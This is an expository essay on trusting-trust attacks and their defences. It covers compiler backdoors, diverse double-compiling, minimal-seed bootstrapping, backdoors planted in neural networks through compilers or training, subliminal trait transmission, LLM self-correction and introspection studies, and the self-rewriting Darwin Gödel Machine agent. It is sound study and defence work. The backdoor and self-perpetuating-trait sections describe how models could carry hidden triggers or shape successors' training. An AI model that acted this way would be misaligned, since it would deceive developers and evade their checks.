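Cox dates Thompson's code to between June 1974 and June 1975, long before Thompson gave the lecture. Thompson also tried it out on colleagues at Bell Labs, where a group working on a version of Unix called PWB copied the compiler without knowing it had been tampered with. A bug made the code's stored copy of its own text grow by one byte each time the compiler compiled itself. The group noticed the compiler growing, and while investigating they broke the copying code and ended up with a clean compiler.

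Accounts differ on how much the PWB group understood. Thompson said in 2023 that they never found out what it was, while John Mashey, who was in the group, describes it as a discovery. An avoidable mistake gave the attack away, and the version Thompson kept doesn't have it. All the accounts Cox collected agree that the compiler never spread beyond PWB.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relays a programmer's account of another, apparently less friendly case. The programmer, Mike Stute, says he spent 15 days trying to change a program that kept undoing his changes. He worked out that the compiler was responsible and recompiled it from source, but that didn't help. A former graduate student had altered the compiler so that it tampered with itself when recompiled and also added a secret password to the login program.

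### Compiling the compiler twice

For a long time, many programmers believed that the attack had no good defence. In a very short online posting in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested one that uses a second compiler to check the first. Wheeler developed it in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

The suspect binary, A, supposedly came from compiling its clean source, S, with an earlier copy of A. The second compiler, T, has a different origin but can also compile S.

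| Step | Source | Compiler that runs | Result if A is untampered | Result if A is tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | S | A | Identical to A | Identical to A |
| 1 | S | T | B, which behaves like A but has different bytes | B, which is an untampered compiler |
| 2 | S | B | C, identical to A | C, different from A |

Two compilers almost never turn a large program into the same machine instructions, so comparing B with A would be pointless. But if A is untampered, A and B are both translations of S, so they should do the same thing when they run. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers turn a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. In step 2, the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler, so that output should be the same bit for bit.

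If Cox's tampered compiler were A, it would pass the preliminary check, because it reproduces its own 12,918 bytes exactly. But T contains no code that looks for S, so B would be clean. B would then compile S into the 10,724-byte version, and the comparison with A would expose the attack.

An older version of the compiler, with different source, often made the suspect binary. In that case, T compiles the older version's source, and the result compiles S. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC (one of the most widely used) and a small one that he had deliberately corrupted.

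### What a match proves

Wheeler gives a formal proof that if C and A are identical, then A corresponds exactly to S. The proof makes several assumptions, of which these matter most:

- T contains nothing that would alter the result of these particular compilations. The same goes for the computers and other tools involved, including the one that compares the files.
- T gives the language the same meaning as the source requires.
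- The compiler that the source describes always produces the same output from the same input.

He also proves that an untampered binary will always match under normal conditions. A mismatch therefore means something is wrong, but the cause may be harmless. In Cox's run, for example, two tampered compilers differed in six bytes only because each contained the name of its source file.

A match doesn't show that the compiler is safe, because the source may contain something harmful. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding code to the programs it compiled to collect usage data. Wheeler says his method wouldn't typically detect this kind of addition. Someone still has to read S, but programmers are used to reading source code, and a match means they don't have to read the binary as well.

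T can be slow, lack features or even contain malicious code, as long as none of that affects how it compiles S. The defender can choose T after the attack, or write a new compiler and keep it secret. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers so that their results still matched.

One objection is that independently written programs often make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked programmers to write many versions of a program separately, and found that if one version failed on some input, the others were more likely to fail on it too. Wheeler replies that two programmers can easily misunderstand the same difficult requirement, but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident. His reply is convincing for deliberate attacks, but a match offers less reassurance about ordinary bugs that two compilers share.

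If engineers used T for everything, they would have to trust it completely, and anyone who tampered with it could corrupt every program they compiled. When they use T only as a check, an attacker has to corrupt both T and the original compiler, and engineers can repeat the test with as many other compilers as they like.

### Tools that run after the compiler

Thompson wrote that other programs that handle programs could also carry such an attack, and so could even *microcode*, the low-level instructions built into a processor. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack with `strip`, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished binaries and never reads source code.

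They tested it on NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system that its developers build from source, starting with about twenty ready-made programs. A tool like `strip` can carry the attack if three conditions hold:

1. The build uses a ready-made copy of the tool before it compiles a new one.
2. The old copy modifies the new one, as `strip` does when it processes the freshly compiled `strip`.
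3. The new copy later does the same to the next one.

Malka and colleagues replaced only the first `strip` with a tampered version and left all the source code unchanged. They then built a complete installer. The tampered tool added a harmless test message to the programs it processed. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build skips `strip`. Every program still compiled, and no functional test failed.

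Compiling with a second compiler wouldn't reveal this attack if both builds used the same `strip`, because the tool would make the same change to both results. This doesn't contradict Wheeler's proof, which assumes that the surrounding tools, including `strip`, are clean. The remedy is to vary every tool that touches the binary, or to start from so little code that people can check all of it.

### Starting from a program small enough to read

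Guix, another system that builds its software from source, has taken the second approach. In 2023, its developers announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that they could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program. Thompson's additions to the compiler were about six times that size, at 2,194 bytes.

The program, called `hex0`, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F) and writes each pair as one byte. For example, the text `58` becomes a single byte with that value. Its own source is a list of such pairs with explanatory comments, so a patient person can compare the source with the binary one byte at a time.

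`hex0` builds a slightly more convenient tool, which builds a better one, and so on up to a simple C compiler. This compiler builds a larger one, GNU Mes, which compiles TinyCC. TinyCC leads to an old version of GCC and eventually to a modern one. Anyone can read the source for each step, and no step depends on a large binary that nobody can explain.

That was not quite true of the build as a whole. A separate program of about 25 megabytes controlled the steps, and the developers hadn't yet managed to replace it. The computer also needed a Linux *kernel*, the central part of the operating system. A related project, live-bootstrap, can start with a tiny kernel written in the same digit pairs and work up to Linux. Its rules are also stricter: according to documentation stored in April 2026, it accepts only a few tiny binaries and rejects files that another program generated in advance. The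 project describes Guix as the furthest along in automating the process, but objects that many Guix packages still contain files that people can't audit.

*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) presents a newer route, using a C compiler called pnut that can start from a *shell*. A shell is the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. Several groups have written shells independently, so engineers can repeat the build with different ones and compare the results, as in Wheeler's method. Huberdeau reported that pnut could also build TinyCC.

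According to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), a complete path for building NixOS, the system that Malka and colleagues attacked, from a tiny program existed as a draft proposal in June 2026. In the same discussion, a developer reported compiling TinyCC on the type of ARM processor that most phones use. These are informal reports of unfinished work, but the method is spreading beyond one system and one kind of processor.

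Go's developers found an arrangement that takes less work. Their compiler is written in Go, but no version has to compile itself. Version 1.4, the last written in C, compiles 1.5, which compiles 1.6, and so on, so anyone can repeat the series and compare the result with the official binary. The result still depends on the C compiler used to build version 1.4.

All of these methods also depend on the processor. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle apply to hardware, but two chips are much harder to compare than two files. Chip makers also often can't legally see the full design of the chips they make.

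GNU Mes, which Guix relies on, shows how the two defences can work together. Its developers compiled it on three different systems with three versions of GCC and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler welcomes this as a real use of his method, but notes that the three systems had a lot in common. The developers later got the same result with TinyCC.

### Compilers that change a model

Developers also compile neural networks to make them run faster on a particular chip. The compiler takes the model's weights and structure and produces a binary that should give the same answers. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler could add a *backdoor* during compilation. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

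The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs. Existing defences examine the training data, the weights or the model's answers, but the data and weights contain no trace of the backdoor, and the answers reveal it only if someone happens to use the trigger. The trigger for text didn't appear anywhere in Wikipedia, so testing the model on ordinary writing would be unlikely to expose it. In *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post about the work on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the group concludes that developers need to know where everything came from, including the order in which the model saw its training data.

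Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can cause problems, because compilers reorder calculations to save time. Computers round the results of calculations, so a different order can give a different answer. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting differences were usually less than a millionth, and that the original and compiled models chose the same category for every test input in a random sample.

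They then designed models to exploit these tiny differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the trigger worked every time. Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, which nobody had designed to contain triggers, and found them in 31. They searched for inputs on which the model was almost evenly divided between two answers, so the result doesn't show that compilation often changes answers in normal use. Comparing a model with its compiled version on a random sample of inputs is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor.

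Both attacks resemble Thompson's login backdoor, but neither copies itself, because the compiled model doesn't compile other models. Recompiling the model with a clean compiler removes Clifford and colleagues' backdoor but not Chen and colleagues', which arises from how the model interacts with an ordinary compiler.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Someone who reads machine instructions can find Thompson's additions. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors in models are harder to find than that. They proved two main results:

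- Whoever trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can add a backdoor that people can't find by asking the model questions. They can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. This holds if nobody can forge digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message.
- For certain simple kinds of model, even someone who can read all the weights and training data can't feasibly tell whether there is a backdoor. This holds if a particular problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve.

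Nobody has proved either assumption, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers sometimes break individual signature schemes, but the result about classifiers works with any secure scheme, so it would fail only if no scheme were secure. Much of the newer cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems, and no efficient way to solve them is publicly known.

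In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformer language models that a defender can't feasibly trigger, even with access to all the weights. But in the same year, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without being able to detect the backdoor. Their method needs the model's task to have a suitable mathematical structure, which most language-model tasks don't obviously have.

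### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The closest thing in machine learning to Thompson's self-copying code may be an unintended effect of training one model on text that another model wrote, which developers often do. *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that this training can pass on traits unrelated to the text.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this second model named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, the first model had learned to give harmful advice. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the second model still sometimes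 gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

Filtering didn't help because the trait wasn't in the meaning of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models start with the same weights, a small enough step of training the second on the first's output moves the second towards the first, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started with different weights.

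### AI that builds AI

Training a model is like compiling a program in that people can read what goes in much more easily than what comes out. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this comparison and argues that developers will have to learn to work out what a network's weights do. That would help with many hidden behaviours, but Goldwasser and colleagues' result suggests it wouldn't reveal all of them.

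Thompson's number 11 remained in the binaries after he had removed it from the source, much as the preference for owls persisted in numbers that contained no reference to owls. If each model in a series trains on text generated by the previous one, a trait could persist even though no one can point to it in the data.

The comparison is weaker for copying. Thompson's code inserted a complete copy of itself each time, whereas the preference for owls passed on only in part, and nothing about liking owls made the second model try to pass it on again. To match the tampered compiler, a model would need a trait that led it to shape its successor's training to preserve that trait. A capable model that wrote or selected the training data might be able to do this, but none of these experiments tested it.

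Wheeler's defence is also harder to apply to models. It works because a compiler's source determines what the compiler should do, so two correct translations must agree. Training data and code don't determine a model's behaviour so exactly. Two teams that use the same data but different random starting weights will get different models, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. If a team instead repeated the training exactly, with the same starting weights, data and rounding, a match would show that the model came from that data. But if a tampered model wrote the data, both runs would contain its influence, just as both builds contain the changes made by a shared `strip`.

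Model developers have the advantage that they can start from random weights, without an earlier model. Earlier models then influence the new one only through the training data and any help they give with the work. Text from an unrelated model should also be less likely to carry a hidden trait across, because traits mostly failed to pass between unrelated models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments.

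For an agent that edits only its scaffold, the language model takes the place of the compiler. Hidden behaviour in the model doesn't need to copy itself, because the same model writes every version of the scaffold. Engineers could have an unrelated model make the same change and compare the results, which is about as close as they can get to Wheeler's second compiler. But the two models would rarely write identical code, so the engineers would have to test whether both versions did the same thing, and a test can easily miss a rare trigger.

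## Language models checking their own answers and reporting their own states

Asking a model to check its own work is easier than bringing in an unrelated model. The model then judges its own output, which is a case of the epistemic circularity that Alston described. But unlike a spell-checker, which gives the same result on its own dictionary every time, a language model can write a wrong answer and then find the mistake on a second reading. Researchers have measured how often this happens. They have also tested whether a model can report on its own internal workings, which would be useful because its weights are hard to interpret.

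### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a simple method on the models of that time. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for mistakes, and answered again with the review in its prompt. The questions were school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

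| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing lowered every score. For the last column, the researchers instead used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review. Earlier studies had reported gains with this method, but it prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Even random guessing would raise the score if someone checked each guess against the correct answer.

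Another reported gain, in a writing task, arose because the request for a revision explained the task better than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the original request, the first drafts scored 81.8% and the revised drafts 75.1%.

These models failed because they couldn't reliably tell which of their answers were wrong. That reason still matters, though the models are long out of date.

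### The same error under two names

A model reviewing an answer can leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these two causes by planting the same error in different places. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model corrects the answer to 2 when the 3 is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when the 3 is in its own reply.

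Tsui calls the difference a *blind spot*. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 50%. Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, on tasks from trivial sums to multi-step maths problems. Their average blind spot was 64.5%, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the open models often had the knowledge needed to correct it.

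The likely cause of the blind spot is the training data. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, learn from texts full of second thoughts. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in several sets of training examples. The median count was zero in the sets for ordinary models, but 30 and 170 in two large sets that reasoning models had generated. When Tsui planted an error in their replies, several reasoning models also tended to start the next part with one of these words. Training an ordinary model on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%.

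Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They found that a range of open models, including some not trained in long reasoning, corrected errors planted in their own reasoning. The two results are compatible, because a model with a 50% blind spot still corrects errors in its own text half as often as it corrects errors in a user's.

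Real mistakes seem to be harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Pretending that someone else made the mistake therefore helps much less in practice, presumably because the model reading the answer has the same knowledge gaps as the model that wrote it. Reflection can also make reasoning models worse, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which flawed reflection reinforced the models' wrong beliefs.

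### Judges that prefer their own writing

Developers often use models to grade or compare answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models have some ability to tell their own text from text written by people or other models. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text.

A model that prefers its own text isn't necessarily making a mistake, since that text may be better, so a test for bias needs a separate measure of quality. If the bias comes from recognising a familiar style, hiding the author's name won't remove it. The blind spot Tsui describes, by contrast, depends on whose message the text appears in. A developer could reduce the blind spot by presenting a draft as the user's, but might need an unrelated model to review the draft to avoid self-preference. A separate reviewer can also fail, as when model reviewers approved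 harmful edits in an experiment on self-editing agents.

### When a self-check helps

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* that checking answers and trying again will improve them even if some of the checks are wrong, as long as the checks' error rates stay within certain bounds.

A simplified calculation illustrates such a bound. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. It then checks every answer and makes one fresh attempt at each question whose answer it rejects, again with a 60% chance of success. The check can miss an error by accepting a wrong answer, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a right one.

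| | Good check | Poor check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 30% | 70% |
| False alarms | 10% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 36 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 28 |
| Answers rejected | 34 | 36 |
| Right on the second attempt | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Final score | 74.4 | 57.6 |

If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *m* the rate of missed errors and *f* the rate of false alarms, the final score is *p* × [1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m* − *f*)]. The check helps whenever *m* + *f* is less than 1, which means it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A coin toss used as the check would have *m* + *f* = 1 and leave the score unchanged.

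In practice, a second attempt helps less, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be the hard ones, and a fresh attempt at those succeeds less often. The model may also replace a right answer with a wrong one if it is given its old answer alongside a mistaken criticism of it.

This second problem is worst for a model that is usually right. Suppose a model gets 950 out of 1,000 questions right and uses the good check, which rejects 95 right answers and 35 wrong ones. If revising spoils 40% of the rejected right answers and repairs 40% of the rejected wrong ones, the model loses 38 right answers and gains 14, so its score falls from 95% to 92.6%. Its score would rise only if the check rejected fewer than about 3.7% of its right answers. This may be why reviewing its answers lowered GPT-4's score so much on maths problems that it usually got right.

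Self-checking should work best when it is easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. Solving a sudoku can take many false starts, but checking a completed grid only means making sure that no row, column or box repeats a number. Yu and colleagues trained models with only a few million parameters on sudoku and multiplication. With self-checking, these models reached the level of large language models on these tasks.

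Reinforcement learning made these tiny models reflect more often and improved their scores on familiar kinds of problems. But it mainly taught them shallow patterns and didn't reliably make their checks more accurate, so a model that often writes "wait" may be no better at finding its mistakes than one that rarely does.

A model can also answer the same question several times and take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues found that, with nine GPT-3.5 responses per maths problem, voting raised the score from 76.7% to 88.2%. A debate between copies of the model, with the same number of responses, reached 83.0%. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but a mistake that the model makes most of the time will win the vote. To catch such a mistake, the model needs new information, such as the result of running its code or using a calculator.

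### Reading a state or inferring it

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. People know when they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while observers have to infer it from that behaviour. A model can describe itself correctly without privileged access.

A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Comsa and Shanahan found in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But a high temperature produces odd sentences, and anyone who reads them can draw the same conclusion. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation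 or less. The models they tested failed this standard because they could judge other models' temperatures as well as their own.

Several kinds of experiment can help to tell reading from inference:

| Experiment | Expected if the model reads its state | Expected if it infers its state from text |
|---|---|---|
| Ask another model to judge from the same text | The other model does worse | The other model does just as well |
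| Change the state but not the text | The report changes to match | The report stays the same |
| Find which parts of the network produce the behaviour and the report | The same parts matter for both | Different parts matter |

Studies have given mixed results on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In work that Zhang and colleagues review, Binder and colleagues found that a model could learn to predict itself better than a second model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues studied 21 models and found no such advantage in judgements about language. They argued that models predict each other well when they are similar, and every model is most similar to itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

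### Injecting a concept

A more direct test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first published in 2025.

As a model processes text, each layer of the network calculates many numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. Lindsey recorded the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for requests about other words, which left a pattern associated with bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

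Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, although this result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. A model that mentioned the concept first might have inferred the injection from its own strange choice of words, as any reader could. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no and found that injections didn't make the model say yes more often.

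Another experiment tested how the model recognises its own words. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model was therefore relying on a trace of its earlier state, and a false trace could mislead it.

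### Noticing that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the most effective layer for each task, one of the models, Qwen3-235B, detected 54% of injections but correctly named only 14% of the concepts. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. When it named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model could detect that something unusual had happened but usually could not identify what it was.

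Some of the model's positive answers also look suspicious. At one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, injections led the model to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald believe that some real detection remains, because the model said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts.

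*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how another open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injections. Some parts of the network promote the answer "no" by default, and an injection activates other parts that suppress them. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the model couldn't detect injections. It reported one in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. Weakening the finished assistant's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7%. Its usual answers may therefore understate what it can detect.

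Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a general sensitivity to anything unusual could explain such results. They compare it to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain measurement is too high. The rule could reliably detect injections without representing anything about the system's own thoughts.

To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when the models could choose between "injection", "manipulation by the prompt" and "neither", they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Detection still has some value because the models are responding to real interference, but their reports don't reliably identify which kind occurred.

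Detecting a disturbance may not take much access to the network either. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple statistical classifier, using the activations at a single point in the network, found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time in the same model and 37.2% of the time in an untrained version with random weights. The disturbance leaves such an obvious trace that finding it is only weak evidence that a model could explain its own reasoning.

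### Training models to report accurately

Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activation of a single neuron in the network. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value, most reports didn't reflect the new value. The models had learned to infer the value from related signals instead of reading the neuron itself, which the researchers call *causal bypass*.

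Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem and made the model's reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill didn't carry over to neurons it hadn't been trained on. Tang and colleagues test with both natural and replaced values, because a model that reports only the replaced ones correctly may just be detecting anomalies.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for signs of an accurate report. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for invented characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character gave random weights to features such as noise and price, so the model couldn't guess the weights from common sense. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe the preferences behind its choices. The correlation between its descriptions and its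 choices was 0.25 at first and 0.83 after more training on the choices alone.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their preferences. The more accurate models relied more on the same parts of the network for choosing and reporting, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the others. A measure like this could help engineers judge a report when they cannot check it another way, though so far it has worked only in this narrow setting.

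### Introspection as a threshold for self-improvement

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues conjectured that a system can keep improving without human help only if it can simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and modify itself accordingly. They expect mistakes to accumulate and progress to stall in systems below this threshold. Von Neumann similarly thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones.

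The introspection they have in mind requires a system to have a description of itself that it can run, like the programs that simulate their own code for a set number of steps. This is much more than noticing an injected concept. They prove that a program that can simulate itself in this way can turn itself into any other program through a suitable series of edits. Conversely, they prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a description of the whole and a way to run it.

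These theorems don't establish the threshold. A system might improve for a long time by changing only some of its parts, as an agent does when it edits its scaffold but not its model. A program that can turn itself into any other program can also make itself worse. Zhang and colleagues accept that performance depends on how the system evaluates and selects its changes, which no automatic gate can do perfectly.

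They describe current language models as having *quasi-introspection*, partial self-knowledge that isn't reliable or complete enough to meet their definition. They also know of no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can process at once.

This obstacle may be smaller than it looks, because engineers could give an agent a copy of its model's weights, which it could run and edit without reading them as text. The agent would then have the description and the simulator that the conjecture requires, even if its model couldn't detect any injected concepts. A model that detected every injection might still have no way to run a copy of itself. The injection experiments are therefore poor evidence about which systems have crossed the proposed threshold.

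## Coding agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

An agent can change its own scaffold without access to its model's internal states. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that does this repeatedly. Their system runs each changed agent on programming tasks and counts how many it solves, rather than looking for a proof as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. A later system, Hyperagents, also lets the agent rewrite the part that decides what to change. In both systems, the agent cannot change the tasks or the scoring.

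### How the loop works

The system starts with a single agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024 whose weights never change. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. The system then repeats five steps, 80 times in each main experiment:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive, the stored collection of earlier versions.
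2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and that task's hidden tests, and then writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. Versions that do well attempt more, up to 200.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

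An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight, 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working versions it has already produced. Before producing any, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047. Once the better agent has produced nine working versions, its weight falls to 0.05, so the weaker one has almost the same chance if it has still produced none. This keeps the system from concentrating on one early success.

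The o1 model, rather than the agent, chooses what to change about the agent, following instructions that the agent can't edit. Because o1 is given the hidden tests, it could in principle pass on the answers. Its instructions rule out proposals that suit only one task, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes.

Each diagnosis also rests on very little evidence, a single failed task. The system sometimes picks that task at random, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a later analysis of the logs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a successor that instead compares several agents' attempts at the same task.

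### Versions that can no longer edit

A change to the scaffold can break the tools that the agent would need to undo it, as with the text editor that couldn't save its own correction. In the main run on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, only 41 of the 80 new versions (51.3%) could still edit code. The system discards the rest, because a version that can't edit code can neither solve programming tasks nor produce another version. It doesn't try to repair them, but their parents stay in the archive and can produce other versions.

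The gate has no other requirement, so it accepts even versions that score worse than their parents. This makes it far from sound if we measure quality by benchmark score. It is roughly complete, though, since a version that can't edit code is never an improvement. Bad versions do limited harm because the system seldom chooses them as parents.

This leniency was useful. The best SWE-bench agent descends from two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents, so a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected them.

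The edit tool was one of the parts that changed, and agents had to use the old tool to write each new one, much as a compiler compiles its successor. Two versions let agents change part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. One added edits by line number and by piece of text, with a safety check that refused an edit if it altered too much of the file's first or last three lines. The other replaced one passage with another and gave an error if the old passage was missing or appeared more than once. The second tool was much simpler, and many later versions built on it.

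### The gains and where they came from

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects. Polyglot, the other benchmark, has smaller exercises in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the comparisons between versions of the system now matter more than the scores.

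| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selected tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the editing agent getting better. The remaining 11 and 10 points suggest that better coding agents also made better edits to themselves.

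This evidence is fairly limited because Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for one SWE-bench run, compared with about $10,000 for a run with a fixed editor or without an archive.

Without an archive, the system always edits its latest working version, so one poor change holds back every later version. It didn't improve at all on Polyglot when run this way.

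Some of the improvements also helped when the agents ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had developed with o3-mini, solved 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent. The paper counts this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a gain of about one percentage point seems to be weak evidence.

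### The version that removed the markers

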